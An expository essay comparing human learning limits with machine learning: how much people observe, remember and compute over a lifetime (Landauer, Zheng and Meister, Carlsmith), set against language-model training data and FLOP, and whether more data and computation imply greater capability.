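# Whether machines can surpass the experience and computation that people accumulate

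## The claim and its premises

Comparisons between machine learning and human learning usually start from how people learn. A person gets one lifetime of experience, has one brain to make sense of it, and can pass on what they learn only by speaking, writing or showing. A computer program can run for as long as its owners choose, on as much hardware as they can pay for, and they can copy whatever it has learned onto another computer. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and psychologists have drawn on this contrast, and several have concluded that machines will overtake people.

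In numbered steps the argument is short:

1. People have limited time to learn, limited memory, limited computation and limited communication with other minds.
2. Machines need not share these limits.
3. So machines can accumulate more observation and more computation than people can.
4. So machines can become more capable than people.

In this argument, "observation" means the data a learner takes in, whether counted in words, hours, bits or another unit. Hardly anybody disputes the first step, although people argue about the sizes. Most of the difficulty is in moving from the third step to the fourth. The word "people" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one person or everybody together with their libraries. A machine that has read more than any living person may still hold less information than the libraries do.

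### From Turing's lecture to Hall's thousandfold speed-up

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, made an early version of the claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected that machines, once they could think at all, would soon surpass people, partly because they would not die and could learn by talking to each other.

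A year earlier, Turing had suggested how such a machine might come about. J. Storrs Hall recounts in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that Turing estimated sixty programmers working at his speed would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. Turing proposed that they instead write a child's mind and educate it. Hall estimates that the teaching would take less than 1% of the labour of writing the adult mind. The proposal matters here because a machine that learns can accumulate experience, unlike one with a finished program.

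Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that even if people lived longer, their brains would at some point reach a limit to what they can learn. He also thought that engineers could build minds that think a million times faster than ours, for which an hour would seem as long as a human life, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells.

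Faster parts do not necessarily make a machine think faster than a brain. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an AI Impacts excerpt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. But the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a great many at once, and Bostrom judged at the time that its total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers.

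Hall's version avoids this problem, since he starts from a finished program that already matches a person and asks what happens when the hardware improves. He expected ten years of Moore's law (the long trend towards faster chips at the same price) to make the program a thousand times faster than a person. It could then take a college course in ten minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The last figure fits a thousandfold speedup, because a thousand times two weeks is about 38 years, a working life. His claim that the program could read an average book in one second does not fit, because it implies that a person can read one in under seventeen minutes. A thousandfold gain in ten years also requires speed to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold and the lifetime's output would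 take a little over a year.

Hall noted that a faster computer does not gain any new function, and he tried to separate the limits of what a machine can learn from the rate at which it runs. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made the same point more bluntly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind at high speed "weak superhumanity", and asked of a dog's mind run very fast, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The example shows that extra time helps only with problems that the mind in question could eventually solve. It does not refute Hall, because his machine begins at the human level, and a sped-up person would get through a great deal of human work. But nobody has established that a human mind could eventually solve every problem of interest.

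### How a language model learns

Hall assumed a program with human abilities. Existing systems get their abilities from training, and a few terms describe how.

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, reads text in pieces called tokens. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For example, "the" is usually one token, while "dishwasher" might be split into "dish" and "washer". The model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts slightly after each error. Because the weights are only numbers, anyone who copies them copies everything the model has learned. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has based an argument on this fact.

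Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding two numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. A person doing one operation a second would need about three billion billion years to do that many.

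Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. A person could do the same with a newspaper by covering the end of each sentence, guessing it, and then checking. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and receives a signal when it succeeds. A child learns to ride a bicycle largely this way, by repeating the movements that kept the bicycle upright.

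### Griffiths's three limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020) uses the comparison with machines to explain people. He asks what problem a mind has to solve and what a good solution would look like. He finds that human minds face every problem with limited time, computation and communication, and he derives familiar features of human thought from each limit.

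Limited time calls for fast learning. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived to collect them. Even with no tigers about, a learner with a finite life should explore while young and later live off what they have found, because new information is worth more when there are many occasions left to use it. And a whole life supplies well under a million hours of experience. Machines can have far more. Griffiths's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which trained on over 400 billion tokens. At 150 words a minute, he calculated, a speaker would have needed more than 5,000 years to say as much. (He counted each token as a word, so the true figure is somewhat lower, and the model is by now an old one.)

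Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of observation. A learner driver who is ready after 20 lessons is more sample-efficient than one who needs 60. Inductive bias is everything other than the data that shapes what a learner concludes. When a parent points and says "dog", a child takes the word to mean the animal and not its tail or its colour, although the pointing fits all three. Griffiths argues that people have a more or less fixed amount of data, so they can learn quickly only if their biases point towards the right answers. Those who build machines can often get more data, and have frequently found this easier than designing good biases.

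Limited computation calls for subgoals. Computer scientists have worked out how to solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves, but the answers fill a gigantic table with little structure in it. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, with intermediate goals such as finishing one side first, and their methods fit into a booklet. The booklet is the better solution for a creature with one brain. Griffiths describes such trade-offs with a formula from AI research. A reasoner of this kind chooses the computation $c$ that maximises

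$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $a$ is an action, $x$ an outcome, $u(x)$ how good the outcome is, and $p_c(x|a)$ the probability that the reasoner gives it after doing the computation. In words: think for as long as the better decision is worth the cost of the thinking. As computation gets cheaper the second term shrinks, and with it the reason for having subgoals at all. Go experts have found some moves of strong programs alien, which Griffiths puts down to this. The programs choose a move for a small expected advantage many steps later, and there may be no intermediate aim for a human player to recognise.

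People cannot send their memories to one another. If they could, less knowledge would be lost when someone died. Instead, they use teaching, language, writing and the division of labour to build up more knowledge than anyone could acquire in one lifetime. Machines that exchange data directly can do without these arrangements, and Griffiths expects many of them to lack these features of human intelligence.

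This is a persuasive account of how people differ from machines, but it explains less about how people differ from other animals. Griffiths says that all vertebrates share the three limits, yet most have no schools or libraries. The limits may therefore create the need for a culture, but something else has to make it possible. Some machines also have similar limits. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which faces much the same problems as a person and might need similar solutions.

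Griffiths speaks of "potentially superhuman machines", but he concludes from the human limits only that systems without them will have "a different flavor of intelligence". Hall started from nearly the same list (a slow route into long-term memory, probably a ceiling on total memory, ageing, death) and reached the opposite view, that machines may become faster and gain capacity but will differ from us only in quantity. He reasoned that human learning may already be universal, meaning that with enough time it could master anything any other learner could. Neither shows that a learner with fewer limits ends up more able.

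### Four claims and a missing premise

The argument runs together four claims that need different evidence:

- The observation claim: a machine can take in more observation than one person can in a lifetime.
- The computation claim: a machine can use more computation than one brain does in a lifetime.
- The pooled claim: a machine can have more of either than humanity has between all its members and records.
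- The ability claim: a machine with more observation and computation will be more capable as a result.

Counting can settle the observation claim. It can also settle the computation claim, though less securely, mostly because the brain's computation is uncertain. The pooled claim is much harder to meet. A model that learns from human writing draws on the pool, so to surpass it the model needs observations that nobody has written down, such as those from experiments or games it plays against itself. Hall argued that whoever can build one human-level machine can build a community of them, and that a scientific community has no evident upper bound on what it can learn. Human-level machines could therefore satisfy the pooled claim, but whether any existing system does remains an open question.

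The ability claim does not follow from the other three. Suppose a person takes in $N$ examples in a lifetime and needs $n$ of them for each new skill, which gives $N/n$ skills. A machine that takes in $k$ times as many examples and needs $r$ times as many per skill will learn $(k/r)(N/n)$ skills, which is more than the person only if $k > r$. If it took in a thousand times as many examples but needed ten thousand times as many per skill, it would learn a tenth as many skills as the person. The observation claim sets $k$ but not $r$, which depends on sample efficiency. Extra computation may lower $r$ by letting the machine do more processing on each example, but the size of that effect has to be measured.

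Even this calculation favours the machine, because it assumes that a finite number of examples is enough to learn any skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) describes a program for which that assumption fails. The program stores every situation it has met with the right response, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data, it can handle any task whose situations its builders can sample densely, such as a video game. But more data does not improve its ability to generalise to situations unlike any it has stored. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 were much like this program. That judgement of particular systems is dated, but the example does not depend on it.

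For this reason Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills across a range of tasks, allowing for how hard the tasks are to generalise to. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that so broad a concept reduces to learning efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The ability claim doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, because it concerns what machines can do. A machine that needs far more experience than a person to learn a job may still do it better. Chollet's own example allows for this in any task that can be sampled densely.

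$r$ does not have to be high either. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. But efficiency involves a trade-off, because it depends on inductive bias. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can beat chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it is used on. Hall reports a related objection to learners of unlimited scope, that the faster a system learns, the stronger its bias must be and the more easily it gets stuck on a wrong idea. He wonders whether a single mind, freed from the human limits on memory and lifespan, might become so fixed in its ideas that further experience would teach it little. His remedy is again the community, whose members start from different biases, so that some of them may have one that suits the problem.

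The missing premise is that, on the tasks in question, a machine's extra observation and computation more than make up for any lower sample efficiency, and that its learning does not level off below human performance. This premise is easiest to satisfy where new data cost little more than electricity, as in Go, where a program can generate games by playing itself. It is hardest to satisfy where data are scarce for everyone. Griffiths gives the examples of particle physics, cosmology, and software that has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it.

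## How much one person observes and remembers

The ratio of a machine's intake to a person's (the $k$ of the last section) depends on what one counts. Someone who reads a page of a novel takes in 300 words, or about 1,500 characters. By one estimate, their eyes send the brain several billion bits while they read it. A week later, they might remember enough to answer a dozen questions about the page.

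A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. Ten bits settle a choice among 1,024 equally likely options. The unit measures how many alternatives an answer rules out, regardless of how useful the answer is. According to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its loose use in other fields. His concern applies here, since the estimates below differ by a factor of a hundred million, mostly because they measure different things.

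### What stays in memory

The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate of human memory in 1986. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. They took a test minutes or days later, when they had already forgotten some of the material. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a faint memory could improve the score, and Landauer often subtracted the score of people who had never seen or heard the material. He then divided the number of bits people had retained by the time they had spent learning.

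Landauer found that people remember close to two bits per second for every kind of material he tested. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thought this estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and he pointed out that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle.

Two bits per second seems too few, since people can recognise a face after twenty years. The psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over three days, for several seconds each. *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) reports that the participants still recognised more than 90% a week later, although Standing's 1973 paper gives about 83% for the set of 10,000. The review also describes a study in which people recognised almost all their high-school classmates from yearbook photographs fifty years after leaving school.

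But recognising a picture takes very little information. One of Landauer's methods, which Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe, was to imagine that memory files each picture under a random code. Suppose the code has $b$ bits, and the test shows an old picture beside a new one. The old picture always matches its stored code. The new one matches some stored code by accident with probability

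$$1 - e^{-10{,}000/2^b}$$

and then the person has to guess, and is wrong half the time. To get 83% right, they can afford accidental matches in 34% of trials, which requires a code of about 14.6 bits. To get 90% right they need 15.5 bits. So 10,000 pictures need about 150,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, which is less than one ordinary photograph takes up on a phone. At five seconds per picture, the rate is three bits per second, near Landauer's figure. (This is a consistency check and not independent support, since the method is his.) It is also a minimum, because someone who remembered every leaf on every tree would pass the same test with the same score.

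Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits it takes to specify what an adult knows about English. They assumed an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and allowed 10 bits for each word's sound and 2 bits for its frequency. The frequency estimate came from an experiment in which 251 people chose the more common of two words and were right 76.6% of the time, about what one would expect if people sorted words into four levels. Meaning was the hardest part to estimate. They treated a meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, and judged from distances between words in a lexical database that locating it takes roughly one bit per dimension. That is 300 bits per word, or 12 million bits for all 40,000. Speech sounds and grammar together added fewer than 1,500 bits.

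The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of it comes from allowing 300 bits per meaning. The lowest estimate, 0.8 million bits, is based on the assumption that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which. That matching takes $\log_2(40{,}000!)$, or about 554,000 bits. The highest estimate, 41 million bits, is about five megabytes, still a small part of Landauer's few hundred. Spread over 18 years, the middle estimate of 12.5 million bits comes to about 1,900 bits a day, or sixteen minutes of learning at two bits per second. The estimate covers only knowledge of the language, so it includes knowing what "Paris" means but not knowing your way around the city.

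### From a billion bits to ten

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured how fast people act on information, rather than how much of it they keep. They asked how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this means a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

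Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, but some tasks separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record-holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 5 bits per second.

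Ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister also list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech in 17 languages at 39, but listening to English at 13. The difference probably reflects how much of language's predictability each method removes. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found only 3 to 4 bits per second for a narrower ability, choosing what to attend to and how to respond.

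The senses deliver far more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision, produces about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye produce about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this before sending it through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Under strong stimulation, each fibre can fire perhaps 50 times a second, and each firing carries about two bits, so the nerve can carry up to about 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of 10<sup>7</sup>, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea-pig retinas.

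Most of this information disappears quickly. Woodman and Polyn describe a first memory store that holds nearly everything in view for about a quarter of a second. People can keep about three of those objects in mind long enough to use them, and they later forget much of what is left. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of meaningless syllables and tested himself on them. He forgot half of each list within an hour and remembered about a fifth after two days.

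The main objection to the ten-bit figure is that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which people rely on to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Xie and Alanwar report a published comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that most of the information a person processes is used for this control. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including this information would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had similarly argued that standard tests of pointing speed underestimate the capacity of the motor system, because they leave out most of what skilled movement involves.

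Part of this dispute is over what the number counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the rate of "task-relevant" information, meaning distinctions that change the outcome of the task. The same finger movement carries more bits at a piano than at a keyboard, because how hard a pianist strikes a key changes the music, while how hard a typist strikes one doesn't change the letter.

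Experience might also shape the brain without passing through attention. Zheng and Meister argue that this adds little information, citing an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if the cortex adapted perfectly, they say, it learned only that edges lie within a 40-degree range rather than anywhere in 180 degrees, which is worth about 2 bits. That estimate is fair for simple statistics of this kind, which are much the same everywhere in the visual field, but it doesn't measure how much a child's visual system learns in coming to recognise faces, tools and handwriting. Ten bits per second is therefore a reasonable ceiling for facts and deliberate choices, but nobody has shown that it covers everything experience changes in a brain.

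### A lifetime in words and bytes

Eighty years of 16-hour days are about 1.7 billion seconds, or 470,000 hours, which fits Griffiths's bound of well under a million hours. At Landauer's two bits per second, a person would end up remembering about 0.4 gigabytes. At ten bits per second, they could have taken in 2 gigabytes. One optic nerve running at 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second would have delivered about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes), which is ten million times as much as those 2 gigabytes.

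Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that it had trained its open model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets that any developer has reported for an open model. At four bytes and three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 144 terabytes of text, or 27 trillion words. Saying it all aloud at the speaking rate Griffiths used would take about 340,000 years, compared with his estimate of about 5,000 years for GPT-3's text.

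Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so someone who read during every waking hour for eighty years would get through 6.7 billion words. The training set is 4,000 times as long, and real people take in far fewer words than this reader would.

| What one counts | One person, 80 years | Training set, 36 trillion tokens | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6.7 billion, reading all day | 27 trillion | Training set, 4,000 times |
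| Bits after allowing for predictability | 2 GB, at 10 bits per second | 18 TB, at 1 bit per character | Training set, about 9,000 times |
| Raw bytes, optic nerve at 10<sup>7</sup> bits per second | 2 PB | 144 TB | Person, 15 times |
| Raw bytes, optic nerve at 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second | 21 PB | 144 TB | Person, 150 times |

Zheng and Meister reached ten bits per second for typing by counting one bit per character of English, so the second row counts the training text the same way. This gives 18 terabytes, which is a rough figure because Qwen3's training text is in many languages. Comparing the 144 terabytes of raw text with 2 gigabytes of human throughput would exaggerate the machine's lead eightfold.

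Text-trained models have therefore observed far more than a person if we count words, but less if we count signals from the eye.

### LeCun's four-year-old

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the world works, because a small child has already taken in at least as much sensory data as the largest language models have read in text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an early version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of about two million optic nerve fibres delivers 10 bytes a second. The total is about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, which LeCun estimated was fifty times the text used to train the largest language models.

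A later version of LeCun's comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, drops the factor of fifty and puts all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes each. Over 16,000 hours, the visual input averages 1.7 megabytes, or 14 million bits, a second, close to the estimate scaled up from guinea pigs. The early version assumed roughly ten times that rate, near the most that optic nerves could carry under constant strong stimulation.

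The argument has to allow for how repetitive video is. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) calculates that a high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits before compression, so thirty frames a second need 1.5 billion bits. The New York Times puts the streaming rate of high-definition video at about 5 million bits per second. Compression therefore keeps only about one part in 300, and the film still looks fine. At that streaming rate, the child's 16,000 hours come to 36 terabytes, which is close to the 18 terabytes of text left after the discount for predictability.

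Even 36 terabytes overstates how much distinct information the child sees. Video compression mostly removes repetition within a frame and between neighbouring frames, so it misses most of the repetition in seeing the same kitchen every morning. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* reduces its estimate by a further factor of ten, to 25,000 bits per frame, to account for redundancy and the limits of perception. That factor is more an assumption than a measurement. Applying it lowers the child's total to about 5 terabytes, which is less than the text.

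LeCun's answer to this, also in Le's notes, is that a learner needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from the rest, as a language model predicts the next token, and it can only do this if the parts are related. Nobody could learn anything from a video of random dots. He is right, so compressed size isn't a fair measure of how much a video can teach. Raw size isn't either, because the thousandth hour of video of the same kitchen is as large as the first and teaches much less. We therefore can't tell from the byte counts whether the child has had more to learn from.

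Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive none of the visual data and still grow up with human intelligence. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ mainly over colour. They also quote a table from the 1980s that puts touch at about 10<sup>6</sup> bits per second and hearing at 10<sup>5</sup>. On those figures, a blind four-year-old has received about 8 terabytes through touch and hearing, which is less than the text even after its discount. The sheer volume of visual data therefore can't be necessary for human-like understanding, though some contact with the physical world may be, as LeCun believes.

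Besides, machines are not restricted to text. LeCun's comparison only describes how people have trained language models so far, and he himself wants to train machines on video. At streaming quality, video of everything a person sees in eighty waking years would take up about one petabyte, which fits on fifty 20-terabyte hard drives.

### Whether people run out of room

Taking in data is useful only if the learner can store what it learns. Zheng and Meister calculate an upper bound on the brain's storage capacity by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and the strength of each can represent about 5 bits, so the total is $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or roughly 60 terabytes (they round it to 50). They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain.

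The bound also holds only if memories are stored in synapses. Most neuroscientists think they are, but Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, gives reasons for doubt. Most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks, yet memories last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook's proposal that cell nuclei store memories is speculative, but if it is correct, the synapse count doesn't bound human memory.

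Researchers can measure a language model's capacity more directly, since they choose what it has to memorise. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it can predict about them.

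For a model with a trillion parameters, these rates give 250 to 450 gigabytes. That is a long extrapolation, because both teams worked with much smaller models. If it holds, the model could store roughly 600 to 1,100 times what Landauer estimated a person retains over a lifetime, but less than a hundredth of what the synapse count allows. The comparison with Landauer's estimate sets the model's capacity against the amount a person retains, but it still suggests why a chatbot can recall the plots of more novels than any reader.

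The model is also limited by how much it can store, whereas a person is limited by how much they can take in. The model's training text contains about 18 terabytes after discounting for predictability, which is 40 to 70 times what its weights can hold. It can't store most of that text word for word, so it has to store patterns that cover many passages. A person taking in ten bits per second would need over two million years of waking life to fill the brain's 60 terabytes.

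Human learning is therefore limited more by how much reaches lasting memory than by how much the brain can store. An optic nerve carrying 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second would fill the same 60 terabytes in under three months of waking time if the brain kept everything. People learn slowly because they notice and remember so little of what reaches their senses. Extra storage would not help someone who has used little of what they have, but more time would, and so would better teaching, because more of what they take in would be useful.

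How much of the brain's storage is unused depends on how efficiently it uses its synapses. If the brain needed 30,000 bits of synaptic capacity for every bit it remembered, a lifetime at ten bits per second would just about fill it. Zheng and Meister take the surplus to mean that the brain has room to store information inefficiently, but nobody has measured how inefficient its storage is. Memory experiments have not found the limit to learning that Minsky expected, and Woodman and Polyn conclude that long-term visual memory has no apparent limit. But the people in those experiments had lived ordinary lifespans, so the experiments could not have detected a limit that takes several centuries to reach.

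## Estimates of computation: a brain's lifetime against a training run

Neurons do not add or multiply numbers, so nobody can count a brain's FLOP directly. The most detailed attempt at a conversion is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He compares this with planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals.

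### Four ways to estimate a brain's rate

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting events at synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a pulse, or spike, through its synapses. Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each probably receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Several earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which would take more energy than the brain can supply. According to one study Carlsmith cites, even 1.8 spikes per second from each neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

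Multiplying these figures gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arriving at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike takes one FLOP, because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Allowing 100 FLOP per spike leaves room to model how the effect builds up and fades, and the changes in synapses through which people learn. Together, these assumptions give a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Working out when each of the brain's 100 billion neurons should fire takes about the same amount of computation again.

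This estimate could be too low, because it assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse while nothing is arriving there. If the computer had to update every synapse once a millisecond, it would need 10<sup>17</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. One team needed a large artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, and at that rate the whole brain would need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. But the estimate could also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program may not have to represent all of them. Counting the brain's low-level events may also inflate the estimate, just as counting transistor switches would badly overestimate an ordinary computer's FLOP, since a chip may use 3,000 transistors for one 8-bit multiplication.

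The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, which researchers understand better. He treated it as a detector of edges and motion that performs 100 calculations, ten times a second, for each of its million output cells, or 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second in total. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives as little as 10<sup>12</sup> by number of neurons and as much as 10<sup>15</sup> by number of synapses. Newer artificial networks that predict how retinal cells fire need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec allowed, which would put the brain between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. Moravec left out much of what a retina does, such as adapting to dim light, while the newer networks may be far bigger than necessary.

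Carlsmith tried the same approach with programs that recognise images, and got 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. He had to guess what share of the visual cortex's work such a program does, and he admits that this question may have no good answer.

The brain's energy use sets a rough upper limit on the computation needed to match it. By a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace it, then 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second is enough. Neither assumption follows from physics, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything. Carlsmith accepts the limit mostly because the brain seems far less efficient than Landauer's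 minimum allows. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times that minimum.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts compared the rate at which spikes cross synapses with supercomputers' scores on a standard test of how fast they move data, then assumed that brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. That gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Comparing the brain with a single graphics chip of the time suggests no more than 10<sup>14</sup>, because the chip seems to move data faster than the brain. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of those chips, which together would perform at least 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith had not checked these communication figures and gives them little weight.

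Overall, he judges that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough. He finds anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

### Why there is no agreed conversion

Estimates of the brain's computation differ partly because they count different things. *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) gives a few trillion operations per second if only the information in the brain's spikes counts. The figure rises to 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> if each firing of a neuron or synapse counts, and to 10<sup>19</sup> if each molecule that carries a signal across a synapse counts. Better measurements would not remove these differences, because they come from the choice of what to count.

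Carlsmith avoids some of this by asking only what a computer would need to do the brain's tasks. But then he has to know which biological details affect how well the brain does them, and neuroscientists often don't know. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

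Without that knowledge, much depends on where one puts the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed start from a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start from the full biology and want evidence before they leave anything out. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but warns that the people he spoke to may have favored lower numbers more than the field does.

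### Thirty years against one training run

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, including sleep, when neurons keep firing. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a brain would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These are about 20 and 500 times the brain's thirty-year total.

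| Brain's rate, FLOP per second | Thirty years, FLOP | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | One fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1/50,000 as much | 1/2,000 as much |

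So whether GPT-4 had more computation than a thirty-year-old depends on where in Carlsmith's plausible range the brain falls. Grok 4 had more even if the brain is at the top of that range. A person would have had more than Grok 4 only if the brain runs at more than 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second over thirty years, or more than 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> over eighty. The computation claim is probably true of the largest training runs, but not certain, because some of the estimates above are that high.

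The comparison favours the person in two ways. Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computation that would be enough to match the brain, so the person's total would be smaller if a more efficient program could do the same. That total also includes everything a brain does in thirty years, such as maintaining balance, while the training figures leave out the computation a model does once people are using it. Training runs since Grok 4 may also have been larger, which would raise the ratio.

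### Humanity's brains and the world's AI chips

A training run is tiny compared with the computation of humanity as a whole. If each brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per second and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about a minute. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second each, they would need an hour and three quarters, and at 10<sup>17</sup>, less than a second.

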